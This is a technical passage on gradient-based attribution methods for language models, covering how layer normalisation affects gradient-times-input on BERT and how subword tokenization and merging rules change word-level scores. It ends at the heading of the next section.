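On BERT, the gradient norm is far ahead of gradient-times-input in every case. The L1 norm gives the same figures as the L2 norm, and explaining the probability instead of the logit makes almost no difference to any of these three scores. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input beats the norm in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions are both on IMDb, where the two tie on single tokens and the norm wins on tokens in context. With two-token shortcuts, the norm's precision on the LSTM is close to 0.5, so on average its top two places contain only about one of the two tokens.

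Integrated Gradients worked best on BERT with the mask token as a baseline, reaching a precision of 0.47 to 0.99. LIME with 3,000 masked versions of each text reached 0.59 to 1.00. Both can find a single inserted token about as well as the gradient norm on some datasets, but are much worse at finding pairs.

These results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two labels, and concern shortcuts made of individual tokens. They still show that no single ranking of the rules holds for every model, because changing only the model reverses the order of the norm and gradient-times-input.

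### Right token, wrong sign

A second measure in the same paper suggests that the mean and gradient-times-input scored poorly on BERT because they often found the inserted token but gave it the wrong sign.

This measure is the average depth: how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the shortcut tokens. For gradient-times-input and single tokens in IMDb, precision was 0.59 and average depth was 106. The token was therefore at depth 1 in 59% of texts. For the average to come to 106, its depth in the other 41% must have averaged

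$$\frac{106-0.59\times 1}{0.41}\approx 257$$

The reviews average about 200 tokens, and somewhat more after BERT splits words into subwords. So when the inserted token was not at the top, it was usually near the very bottom. The same calculation gives an average depth of about 24 for SST-2, where texts have about 20 tokens. For Toxicity it gives 55, which is harder to interpret because comment lengths vary so much.

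Bastings and colleagues rank tokens by signed score, placing those that push most strongly towards the prediction at the top. When a token that determined the output is ranked at the bottom, its large negative score marks it as strong evidence against that output. The signed mean shows a similar pattern, with missed tokens at an average depth of about 20 on SST-2 and 223 on IMDb.

A random sign would explain these figures quite well. If the inserted token has by far the largest gradient and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the token will rank first about half the time and last about half the time. Precision for the mean on BERT is slightly below one half, between 0.38 and 0.45 in all nine cases. The paper doesn't report precision for rankings by magnitude, which would probably have been much higher. But ranking by magnitude discards the sign, the main advantage of gradient-times-input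 over the norm.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM because BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the gradient less noisy. This could explain why the norm does well, but not why two other scores do badly with the same gradient.

### What layer normalisation removes

One possible explanation, which Bastings and colleagues don't discuss, lies in the way BERT reads its embeddings. It adds vectors for the token's position and for the part of the input it belongs to, then passes the sum through layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, $\bar x$, from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

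$$y_k=\frac{x_k-\bar x}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Learned scaling factors and offsets follow, but they don't affect the argument.

The vector (1, 3, 5) has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so normalizing it gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Doubling the vector to (2, 6, 10) gives the same result if $\epsilon$ is negligible, and so does adding 7 to every entry. If a token's vector reaches the rest of the model only through this normalization, neither change can affect the output.

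Gradient-times-input measures the effect of rescaling the vector, and the mean measures the effect of adding the same amount to every entry. Normalisation removes both changes, so both scores are zero, or very nearly so, however important the token is. The L2 norm still reflects every change that normalisation preserves. For example, if the output is the first entry after normalisation, its gradient at (1, 3, 5) is about (0.10, −0.20, 0.10). The mean is 0 and the dot product is $0.10 - 0.61 + 0.51 = 0$, but the L2 norm is 0.25.

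Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove a more exact version for gradient-times-input. Summed over the entries, the score before normalisation equals the score after it multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the score remains, which has been called a relevance collapse. At that size, rounding errors can be larger than the true score. These errors would tend to be largest for tokens with large gradients, and their signs would be more or less random, which would explain why the inserted tokens appear at both ends of the list.

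The same reasoning predicts what Integrated Gradients will do with an all-zero baseline. Along the path, every token's vector is $\alpha x$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Normalisation undoes the scaling, so the output is the same at every point except extremely close to zero. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$, because moving a shorter vector by a given amount changes its direction more. With $m$ equal steps, the score is

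$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,(g\cdot x)=\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m\Big)(g\cdot x)$$

The factor in front is about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000, but it is the same for every token, so Integrated Gradients should rank tokens exactly as gradient-times-input does, no matter how many steps the analyst uses.

The BERT results match this prediction. From a zero baseline, the precision of Integrated Gradients equals that of gradient-times-input to two decimal places in all nine cases, whether it uses 100 or 1,000 steps and whether the target is the logit or the probability. The two no longer match with the mask baseline, as expected, because the vector's direction changes along a path from one non-zero vector to another. With this baseline, precision on single tokens in SST-2 is 0.71 for the logit and 0.48 for the probability.

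If this is what happened, the scores also violate completeness, because they sum to almost zero while the output for an all-zero input generally differs from the output for the real text. The whole difference arises in a tiny stretch of the path next to the baseline. With a standard deviation of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-12}$, that stretch is around $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, so the first of 1,000 steps, at $\alpha = 0.001$, is already past it. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs would reveal the problem.

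The explanation depends on where the gradient was taken, and the paper leaves this open. It defines $x_i$ as the output of a trainable embedding layer, but doesn't specify whether this includes the position vector or whether it comes before the normalisation. The exact match with Integrated Gradients suggests that $x_i$ was the full sum before normalisation. If only the word's own vector $w$ had shrunk towards zero, the position vector $p$ would have remained and the output would have changed along the path. Gradient-times-input for the word alone would not be zero either. Because $g\cdot(w+p)\approx 0$, it would be about $-g\cdot p$, so the word's score would mainly reflect its position, with the sign reversed. (Here $p$ includes the vector for the part of the input.)

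Gradient-times-input is of some use on some transformers. Ali and colleagues tested it by starting with a text made entirely of unknown-word placeholders and restoring the real tokens, highest score first. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They also tested a repaired version that treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant when computing the gradient, so that normalisation can't cancel the effect of shrinking a vector. A second repair does the same for the attention weights, which also distort the scores because they depend on the tokens.

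| Ranking | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Attention repaired | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Normalisation repaired | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both repaired | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Plain gradient-times-input does much better than random here, so its scores are not pure noise. But nearly all of the improvement comes from fixing the normalisation, which is consistent with normalisation being the main source of error. The fix takes only small code changes and keeps the sign of each score.

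### The same sentence in two languages

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) provides more evidence on the mean. Zaman and Belinkov trained two multilingual relatives of BERT, mBERT and XLM-R, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the models the same sentence pairs in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French. They argue that an attribution that reflects how the model works should give high scores to matching words in both languages. They matched the words automatically and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores.

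| Score for each token | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|
| Mean of absolute gradient entries | 0.568 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.566 |
| Mean of gradient times embedding, entry by entry | 0.059 |
| L2 norm of gradient times embedding, entry by entry | 0.720 |
| L2 norm of the embedding alone | 0.697 |

The labels in this literature are easy to misread because "mean" can refer to different calculations. The mean of the absolute entries is the L1 norm divided by $d$, so it ranks tokens the same way as the L1 norm and is different from the signed mean that failed on BERT. The mean of the entry-by-entry products is $g\cdot x/d$, which gives the same ranking as ordinary gradient-times-input.

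A figure for the signed mean can be inferred from the results for guided backpropagation, which changes the gradient only at ReLU units. With the L2 norm, its results are identical to those of the plain gradient, so these models evidently had no ReLUs for it to change. Its mean is therefore the signed mean of the plain gradient, and its correlation between languages is 0.003. Taking absolute values before averaging raises the correlation to 0.568. Layer normalisation would explain the near-zero correlation if it left only rounding error in the signed mean.

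Zaman and Belinkov recommend the L2 norm of the entry-by-entry products as the most faithful score. In the earlier example, this score is 4.24 for A, 1.41 for B and 2.83 for C, which gives the same order as the gradient norm. A's products, 3 and −3, cancel in the dot product but not in the norm. The score measures sensitivity to small proportional changes in each entry separately, and it has no sign.

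The evidence for the recommendation is weak, however, because the length of the embedding alone has a correlation of 0.697. That length would be the same if the model gave the opposite answer, so it can't explain the answer. Much of the 0.720 correlation could arise because words and their translations have embeddings of similar relative length.

The gradient does better in another of their tests. It uses e-SNLI, a dataset in which people marked the words that justify each label, and measures how well each score ranks the marked words at the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gradient norm reached 0.653, the L2 norm of the products 0.651, the embedding's length 0.437 and ordinary gradient-times-input 0.395. But people may mark words that the model didn't use. Zaman and Belinkov also removed the top-ranked words and measured the fall in the predicted probability. The average fall was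 0.295 for gradient-times-input and 0.315 for the L2 norm of the products, so the choice of rule made little difference.

### Decoders such as Llama

The argument about normalisation doesn't carry over exactly to Llama-type decoders. BERT normalises the embedding before the first residual connection, so no part of the embedding can bypass normalisation. In Llama, one copy of the embedding is normalised and passed to the attention step, while another skips both and is added to the attention output.

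Suppose the embedding is (2, 0) and the attention step adds (0, 1), giving (2, 1). If the embedding shrinks to (1, 0), its normalised copy stays the same, so the token's own contribution to the attention step doesn't change. But the sum is now (1, 1), which points in a different direction, and the next normalisation doesn't remove that difference. Rescaling therefore affects the output, and gradient-times-input need not be zero. Llama's normalisation divides by the vector's size without first subtracting the average, so the signed mean need not be zero either. Each normalisation still removes part of the effect of rescaling, so gradient-times-input may understate some tokens.

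In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) compared the rules on six decoders: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. They gave each model a prompt with worked examples of an unstated rule, followed by a question. In one task, most examples fit two rules. Turning "a a" into "a a a a" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. Only one example, such as "t t t" becoming "t t t t t", shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution passed if it gave this example the highest score or, by a looser criterion, one of the two highest. With ten examples, guessing would pass 10% of the time by the first criterion and 20% by the second.

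Ye and colleagues used six tasks with 360 questions each. They first trained the models on the tasks, and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. Each example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. They compared the L1 gradient norm, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, and erasure, which blocks the model's attention to an example and measures the change in the output.

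Erasure did best overall, partly because the tasks are designed so that removing the decisive example leaves the rule ambiguous. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm came first in most tasks, particularly when either of the top two places counted, and Integrated Gradients came last in all six. The norm's advantage on BERT therefore also appears on decoders, but much less clearly. No method did well on the three tasks that involved verbs, tenses and capital letters.

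The comparison isn't equally fair to every method. For Integrated Gradients, Ye and colleagues explained only the correct answer, while for the other methods they explained the difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients came last. The norm and gradient-times-input had the same target, so their results are easier to compare. Summing favours the norm because positive and negative gradient-times-input scores within an example can cancel out, while norms only add up. Summing also favours longer examples. However, the overall pattern was the same when Ye and colleagues used each example's highest token score instead of the sum.

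The decisive example is also a less certain ground truth for attributions than an inserted token. In one task, the rule was to pick either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B strongly favored the position rule, answering 98% of questions correctly when position was the rule and 0.5% when it was not. The model would therefore have answered about half the questions correctly without the example, and a faithful attribution might reasonably give the example a low score for those questions.

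Ye and colleagues also tried the adding-or-doubling task on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. The decisive example ranked in the top two 37.6% of the time with the gradient norm, 29.8% with gradient-times-input and 22.7% with Integrated Gradients. For first place, gradient-times-input was slightly ahead of the norm, at 14.9% against 12.4%, but the order reversed when examples were scored by their highest token score instead of the sum. These first-place figures are too close to chance to conclude much from them.

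Gradient methods tended to do worse on the larger models in the study. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the results give little reason to trust any of these scores on much bigger models.

Ye and colleagues suggest that gradient-times-input did no better than the norm because it includes the length of the embedding, which reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency, more than its role in the prompt. The two scores also differ by the cosine between the gradient and the embedding, which can reduce a token's score to zero or make it negative. Ye and colleagues looked for the highest score, so an example with a large negative total would have counted as unimportant, like the inserted tokens at the bottom of the BERT rankings. Ranking the same totals by magnitude would show how much of the norm's lead comes from the sign.

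## What happens when a word is split into several tokens?

A norm or a dot product turns the gradient for one token into one score. People usually want scores for words, but a word can consist of several tokens. The analyst must then either merge the tokens' scores or treat the whole word as one unit from the start. This choice can change which word ranks as most important, even when the model, method and sentence stay the same.

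### How the tokenizer sets the number of features

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to build that vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it reaches a fixed size. In English it might merge "t" and "h" into "th" early on, and later "th" and "e" into "the". The unigram method starts with a very large vocabulary and repeatedly discards the entries that help least in predicting the text. With either method, a common word usually gets its own entry, while the tokenizer has to assemble a rare word from pieces.

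Tokenizers split words based on how frequent the pieces are, so the splits often cut across the meaningful parts of a word. Truong and colleagues give the example of "anticlinal", a term for rock layers folded into an arch.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens for "anticlinal" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30,000 | anti, clin, al |
| RoBERTa | 50,000 | antic, l, inal |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | antic, l, inal |
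| Llama-2 | 32,000 | ant, ic, l, inal |

An attribution method gives this word three scores in BERT and four in Llama-2. Only BERT's split keeps the prefix "anti" as a separate token. A high score for the token "antic" in another split doesn't mean that the model associated the word with antics. Truong and colleagues also ran the tokenizers on 2,089 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended", and even the best tokenizer kept the affix separate in only about 75% of cases.

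Languages that build long words from many suffixes have more tokens per word. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) measures this as fertility, the average number of tokens per word. One example in the paper is "Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük", which means "We left our houses and returned to Ankara". The first word has four tokens, for "house", the plural, "our" and "from". Altinok counts the full stop as a word, so the sentence has 6 words and 13 tokens, a fertility of 2.17.

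Splitting words into tokens changes how much agreement to expect by chance. In this sentence, two random rankings share half of their top three words on average, but only 23% of their top three tokens. So two studies could report different top-k agreement just because one scored words and the other scored tokens.

### Sum, mean or maximum

Suppose one word is split into three tokens with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, and another word is a single token with a score of 0.6. Summing the three scores gives 0.7, which ranks the split word first. Taking their mean (0.23) or their maximum (0.5) ranks it second.

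The same thing happens with real scores. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides each internal vector of a transformer into parts, one for each input token, and follows these parts through the layers. A token's score is its part's contribution to the logit, so the scores add up to the logit. Its examples include the split words "purple", "Darrieux" (from the actress Danielle Darrieux's name) and "Catalonia". The table shows the scores for these words when their pieces are merged by each rule, alongside a one-token word from the same prompt.

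| Split word | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum | One-token word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| purple | 5.25, 0.14 | 5.39 | 2.70 | 5.25 | apple, 4.16 |
| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 2.02 | 2.69 | mother, 2.09 |
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 3.72 | 6.16 | continent, 13.06 |

The "purple" example comes from a prompt that pairs grape with purple and banana with yellow, then asks for the colour of an apple. The scores are for the answer "red". "Purple" is the most important word in the prompt under the sum or the maximum, but "apple" is the most important under the mean. "Darrieux" also ranks above "mother" under the sum and the maximum and below it under the mean. "Catalonia" ranks below "continent" under all three rules.

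The pieces of a word rarely have similar scores. "Catal" scores nearly five times as high as "onia", and "pur" has almost all of the score for "purple". When the second piece of a two-piece word scores near zero, taking the mean gives the word about half the first piece's score. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high score on one piece may mark the point at which the model retrieves the whole word.

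The sum suits scores that add up to something. Gradient-times-input is one such score. If $w$ is the set of tokens in a word, then

$$\sum_{i \in w} g_i \cdot x_i$$

is the rate at which the output changes when the embeddings of all the word's pieces are scaled by the same factor. It answers the same question about the word that each single score answers about its token. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete, so they also have a total to preserve. Adding up the pieces leaves that total unchanged, while taking the mean or the maximum generally breaks completeness.

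Gradient norms have no such total. The L2 norm limits how much the output can rise when an embedding moves a small distance. If two pieces have norms of 3 and 4, and the analyst limits the distance that both move together, the norm for the word is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

and not 7. L1 norms do add up, but their total describes the case in which every number in every piece moves in the worst direction. It can only grow with each extra piece, even when the pieces push the output in opposite directions and would cancel out in a signed score.

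Each rule also has a bias that depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the scores are pure noise, with an average of zero and the same spread for every token. For a word in three pieces, the sum has 1.7 times the spread of a one-token word's score, and the mean has only 0.58 times the spread. Ranking by magnitude would then put split words at the top too often with the sum and too rarely with the mean. Tokenizers mostly split names, technical terms and words from less common languages, so the ranks of these words depend most on the rule.

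Published studies differ in their choice. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses the mean. To show people the most important words in a text, it gives each word the average score of its pieces, such as "ai", "lm" and "ents" for "ailments" in BERT. For whole sentences, however, it adds up the token scores because Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores sum to the output, an argument that applies to words too. Under these two rules, the split word in the invented example would contribute 0.7 to its sentence's score but have a score of only 0.23.

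Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, give each word the maximum score among its tokens when they compare attributions for BERT with the words that people marked as important. This is reasonable for the plain gradient because they score each token by the L2 norm of its gradient, and a word can be important if the output is sensitive to just one of its pieces. They also take the L2 norm for Integrated Gradients, which discards the signs and the completeness property, so summing the token scores loses its main advantage there too. The maximum works less well for signed scores. A word with pieces scored 0.5 and −0.9 would get a score of 0.5, although on balance it counts against the output.

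### One unit from the start

An analyst can avoid choosing a rule for merging token scores by treating the whole word as a single feature before computing attributions. The word's score often differs from the sum of its tokens' scores, even for methods whose scores are additive.

Hong and colleagues show this for two prompts. The table compares their scores for the whole words with the sums of the pieces.

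| Word | Pieces | Sum of the pieces | Score as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | Catal, onia | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | Daniel, le | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | Dar, rie, ux | 6.05 | 4.12 |

The total over the whole prompt barely changes. For the prompt with "Catalonia", it is 26.19 with separate pieces and 26.16 with whole words, a difference that rounding could explain. The 1.05 that "Catalonia" loses therefore goes to other words. Each of the five words after it gains between 0.17 and 0.23, although none of them has changed.

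A likely reason is that DePass's feedforward step divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax, which gives some credit even to parts that are irrelevant to that neuron. If all eight parts are irrelevant, each gets an eighth, so a word split into two pieces gets a quarter. Merging the pieces leaves seven parts, and the word gets only a seventh. The effect can reverse for highly relevant pieces, because merging adds their relevances before the softmax exponentiates them. Two pieces with a relevance of 2 each have a combined weight of $2e^2 \approx 15$ as separate parts and $e^4 \approx 55$ as one part. This could explain why "Danielle" gained from merging while the other two words lost.

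Shapley values have a similar problem even without a softmax. Suppose one word is split into two tokens, another word is a single token, and the output is 1 if all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. In any order of adding the tokens, the last one gets all the credit, so each token has a Shapley value of ⅓ and the split word has a total of ⅔. If the analyst treats the split word as one unit, each word gets ½. In general, if the word is split into $m$ tokens, its total is $m/(m+1)$, so a finer split makes the word look more important even though the model's behavior is the same.

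Two exact methods can disagree for this reason alone. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives ⅓ to each factor of the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, so summing the word's two pieces gives ⅔. A SHAP analysis that removes whole words gives the word ½. More samples or integration steps would not remove the difference, because neither calculation contains an error.

Zafar and colleagues compared the two approaches for sentences instead of words. They computed SHAP scores for BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. In the direct approach, SHAP removes whole sentences, while in the indirect approach it removes tokens and the analyst then adds up their scores. They explained each text ten times with the same model and measured how much the top quarter of the units overlapped between runs.

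With direct scores for the film reviews, the median overlap was 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. The difference was 25 to 65 points for the medical abstracts and 12 to 36 for the Wikipedia articles. With indirect scores, sentences overlapped less than tokens in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Merging unstable token scores afterwards therefore did little to stabilise them.

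The number of possible masks explains much of this. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 masks plus two for each feature. An average film review has ten sentences, which gives only 1,024 possible masks, about half the number they used. It also has 232 words, which give far more possible masks than anyone could realistically test. Wikipedia articles average 117 sentences, which also give too many masks to test, so the gain from direct scoring was smaller.

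### Removing half a word

Another problem with token-level perturbation methods is that they feed the model broken words. In an example from Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, DistilBERT's tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading". Deleting "un" leaves a piece that spells the opposite action. BERT-type tokenizers mark such pieces as continuations, so the model can usually distinguish this one from the word "loading", but it has rarely seen the fragment without a beginning. If the analyst masks "un" instead, the masked piece could equally be the start of "reloading" or "uploading".

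In other cases the model can still identify the word from the remaining pieces. Removing "ux" from "Danielle Darrieux" leaves "Danielle Darrie", which may be enough for the model to recognise the actress, so the output may hardly change. Removing pieces can also leave an unrelated word. With the GPT-4 tokenizer, "anticlinal" without its last two pieces becomes "antic".

Suppose a word split into two pieces raises the output from 0 to 1, and nothing else in the text affects the output. The table gives the scores for three possible effects of removing one piece.

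| Effect of removing one piece | Output with one piece | Occlusion, each piece | Occlusion, sum | Shapley, each piece | Shapley, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other piece gives the word away | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The word becomes meaningless | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The other piece reads as an opposite word | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing the whole word lowers the output by 1 in every row. Occluding single tokens gives the same result only in the second row, and only if the analyst takes the mean or maximum of the scores. In the first row, a decisive word looks almost irrelevant under all three rules. Shapley values sum to 1 in every row because they also count the case in which both pieces are missing. But they still depend on outputs for half-words, and when other words interact with the pieces, their sum may no longer equal the effect of removing the whole word.

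Removing whole words avoids the problem, but some methods in a comparison may not do this. In the study by Chiang and Lee, LIME removes whole words, while occlusion masks one token at a time and the word gets its highest token score. For a word like the one in the first row, LIME would measure the loss of the entire word and occlusion would measure a tenth of it. The two methods could disagree even if they treated every unsplit word identically. Chiang and Lee don't report how many words BERT's tokenizer split, but their film reviews are largely in everyday English, so the effect may have been small. LIME and occlusion matched the human annotations about equally well on average, though they could still have chosen different words.

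Some evidence suggests that models understand a split word as a whole. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words that begin or end with a token that looks like a negative affix but isn't one. They asked Flan-T5, a language model from Google, whether each word expressed a negation, and it answered correctly for 95.8%. They conclude that the model combines all the pieces and doesn't rely on the apparent affix. If so, the effect of one piece depends heavily on the others, which is when attributions differ most, as the example of $x_1x_2$ showed. However, Truong and colleagues did not remove any pieces, so their results don't show how often a real model behaves like each row of the table.

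### From words to phrases

The same reasoning applies to phrases. If one method highlights "the" and another highlights "ships", both identify the phrase "the ships" as important even though they highlight different tokens. Kamp and colleagues tested whether such cases account for much of the disagreement between methods.

They used DistilBERT and e-SNLI, the same model and dataset as in their earlier study of how to choose $k$. They trained the model with ten random seeds, kept the version whose attributions varied least, and explained its outputs for 9,842 pairs of sentences. The six methods were LIME, Partition SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. A parser grouped the tokens into short phrases that don't overlap, such as "the ships" or "are standing", with each punctuation mark as a separate phrase. The inputs averaged 24.4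 tokens and 15.3 phrases. They counted a phrase as selected if the method selected at least one of its tokens.

The clearest examples are phrases made of a determiner and a noun. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 such phrases in which the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, LIME and Partition SHAP had each selected at least one token. The gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient-times-input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951 (46%). Treating each phrase as a unit removes this disagreement. But the sample includes only phrases that all four methods selected, so the figures don't measure how often methods select the same phrase in general.

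For that, Kamp and colleagues used agreement@k and the rule from their earlier study, which selects tokens that score above the average and above both neighbours. The mean agreement between two methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap at all. For two methods, this measure equals

$$\frac{1 + J}{2}$$

where $J$ is the number of units that both methods select divided by the number that at least one selects. The overlap $J$ was therefore 0.22 for tokens and 0.38 for phrases. Put differently, the share of selected units on which two methods disagreed fell from 78% to 62%, so moving to phrases removed about a fifth of the disagreement.

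Much of the rise in agreement from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases could be due to chance, since two random selections overlap more when there are fewer units to choose from. Kamp and colleagues estimate chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so methods would beat chance by 0.07 on tokens and 0.12 on phrases. But these estimates assume that each method selects four tokens. The rule used to calculate the observed scores selected more than four on average for every method, which raises chance agreement.

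A second test in the same study gives a better estimate. The researchers shuffled each method's scores within each input, applied the same selection rule, and compared the new selection with the original.

| Unit | Mean agreement between methods | Mean agreement with shuffled scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Phrases | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Switching from tokens to phrases raises agreement between shuffled scores as much as it raises agreement between real ones. On a scale corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the methods score about 0.08 for tokens and about 0.09 for phrases, a difference that could come from rounding alone. On this evidence, using phrases makes the methods look more alike but doesn't show that they respond to the same parts of the text.

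Kamp and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that computes the average from positive scores only and selects between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens. With this rule, the best match for gradient-times-input rises from 0.58 on tokens to 0.65 on phrases, but its agreement with shuffled scores also rises, from 0.55 to 0.60. The gain over chance is therefore 0.02, which may reflect a small real effect.

Chance may also explain some of the preferences for certain kinds of word. About 10% of the top four tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input were punctuation marks. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may locate the right area of the sentence without finding the exact token. But a typical input contains two full stops among 24.4 tokens, so a random choice would select punctuation about 8% of the time. A method that picked at random within "the ships" would choose the determiner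 about half the time. Under the original rule, neither method clearly agreed with any other method more than with its own shuffled scores, and Kamp and colleagues call both unreliable. If their scores on DistilBERT are mostly noise, grouping tokens into phrases can't reveal any underlying agreement with other methods.

Larger units also hide important differences between words. Kamp and colleagues point out that the choice between a noun and its modifier can be crucial for some tasks. In "The film was not dull", the phrase "not dull" would get the same credit whether or not the method gave any credit to "not".

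### Image regions and the cost of fine detail

People make a similar choice with images when they score regions, called superpixels, instead of individual pixels. In an experiment by Krishna and colleagues, attributions agreed far better over superpixels than over pixels. But the experiment used different attribution methods for the two, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using superpixels.

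Grouping tokens into a word or phrase, like grouping pixels into a region, leaves the model's input unchanged, whereas changing the tokenizer alters it. Summing over tokens favours words with many pieces, just as summing over pixels favours large regions. But the size of a region depends on the picture and the segmentation, while the number of pieces in a word depends largely on how often the word occurred in the text used to build the vocabulary.

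Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, offer a theory of why fine units make explanations unreliable. They treat a method such as LIME or KernelSHAP as someone trying to receive a message over a noisy line. The message is the list of features that matter, and each masked input is a query whose answer carries a limited amount of information. If $k$ out of $d$ features matter, identifying them takes

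$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

bits. With at most $C$ bits per query, the number of queries $T$ has to exceed roughly

$$\frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. If every feature matters and the analyst wants a precise score for each, the minimum grows in proportion to $d$. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that below the limit, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the problem grows, however clever the method.

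This part is a mathematical argument that depends on what counts as noise. A language model that always gives the same output for the same input has no random noise, but Karakaya and Ercetin also count the part of the output that a sum of separate feature effects can't reproduce, and they model it as random. The theorem is about recovering the answer exactly, so someone who only needs most of the important words could manage with fewer queries.

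Their measurements come from artificial models. In one experiment, two of 12 features determined the output, apart from a little random noise. An exhaustive search found the two features with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, while the regression methods that stand in for LIME and KernelSHAP needed more. In another, they divided a photograph of an astronaut into superpixels, and the model added up the brightness of the face. With 300 queries, the estimated importance matched the true importance well when there were few superpixels, but the match worsened rapidly as their number approached and passed 150 to 300.

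Neither experiment involves text or a tokenizer, so any conclusion about subwords is an inference. If the argument applies to subwords, scoring all 13 tokens of the Turkish sentence would take more than twice as many queries as scoring its 6 words. It could take even more, because the pieces of a word depend on one another for their meaning. A simple sum of separate effects would fit them badly, which in this theory means more noise.

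The thresholds from the photograph don't transfer to text. Müller and colleagues found that KernelSHAP scores for news texts of about 44 words still changed greatly between runs with 300 samples, which should have been ample by those thresholds. Their model was far from a simple sum over words, and KernelSHAP chooses its masks differently from the method in the photograph experiment.

### Changing only the tokenizer or the merging rule

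None of these studies compares the sum, mean and maximum on the same subword scores, although doing so would take little compute. An analyst could compute the token scores once, merge them by each rule, and count how often the top word changes. Repeating this for several attribution methods would show how much of their disagreement comes from the merging rule. The rule would probably have little effect on everyday English and a larger one on Turkish or medical texts, where fertility is higher.

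Some experiments have tested similar choices on units larger than words. Ye and colleagues scored whole worked examples in a prompt and got mostly the same results with the maximum as with the sum. Zafar and colleagues compared scoring sentences directly with summing token scores into sentence scores, keeping the model, the texts and SHAP the same. They then removed sentences in order of importance until the model's prediction changed. With direct scores, they had to remove less text in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 17 percentage points. But direct scoring also reduces sampling noise, so the improvement doesn't show that summing is the wrong rule for exact scores.

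The tokenizer's effect on attributions is harder to isolate. A model learns its embeddings for one vocabulary, so a new tokenizer normally requires a new model, and even two models that differ only in their random starting weights can have different attributions. Deletion tests don't isolate the effect either, because removing one token removes a different amount of text under each tokenizer.

An alternative is to keep the same model and split the word differently. A vocabulary that contains "film" usually also contains shorter pieces that spell it. The model has rarely seen such splits, so its output may change, and the analyst would have to compare only cases where it stays nearly the same. Truong and colleagues did something similar by inserting hyphens, turning "unintended" into "un-intended". The tokenizers then separated the affix more often, and all the models tested became better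 at recognising the negation. Changing how a word is tokenized can therefore change the model's output, in which case the two attributions would explain different outputs.

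## Does it matter whether the logit, the probability or a contrast with another token is explained?

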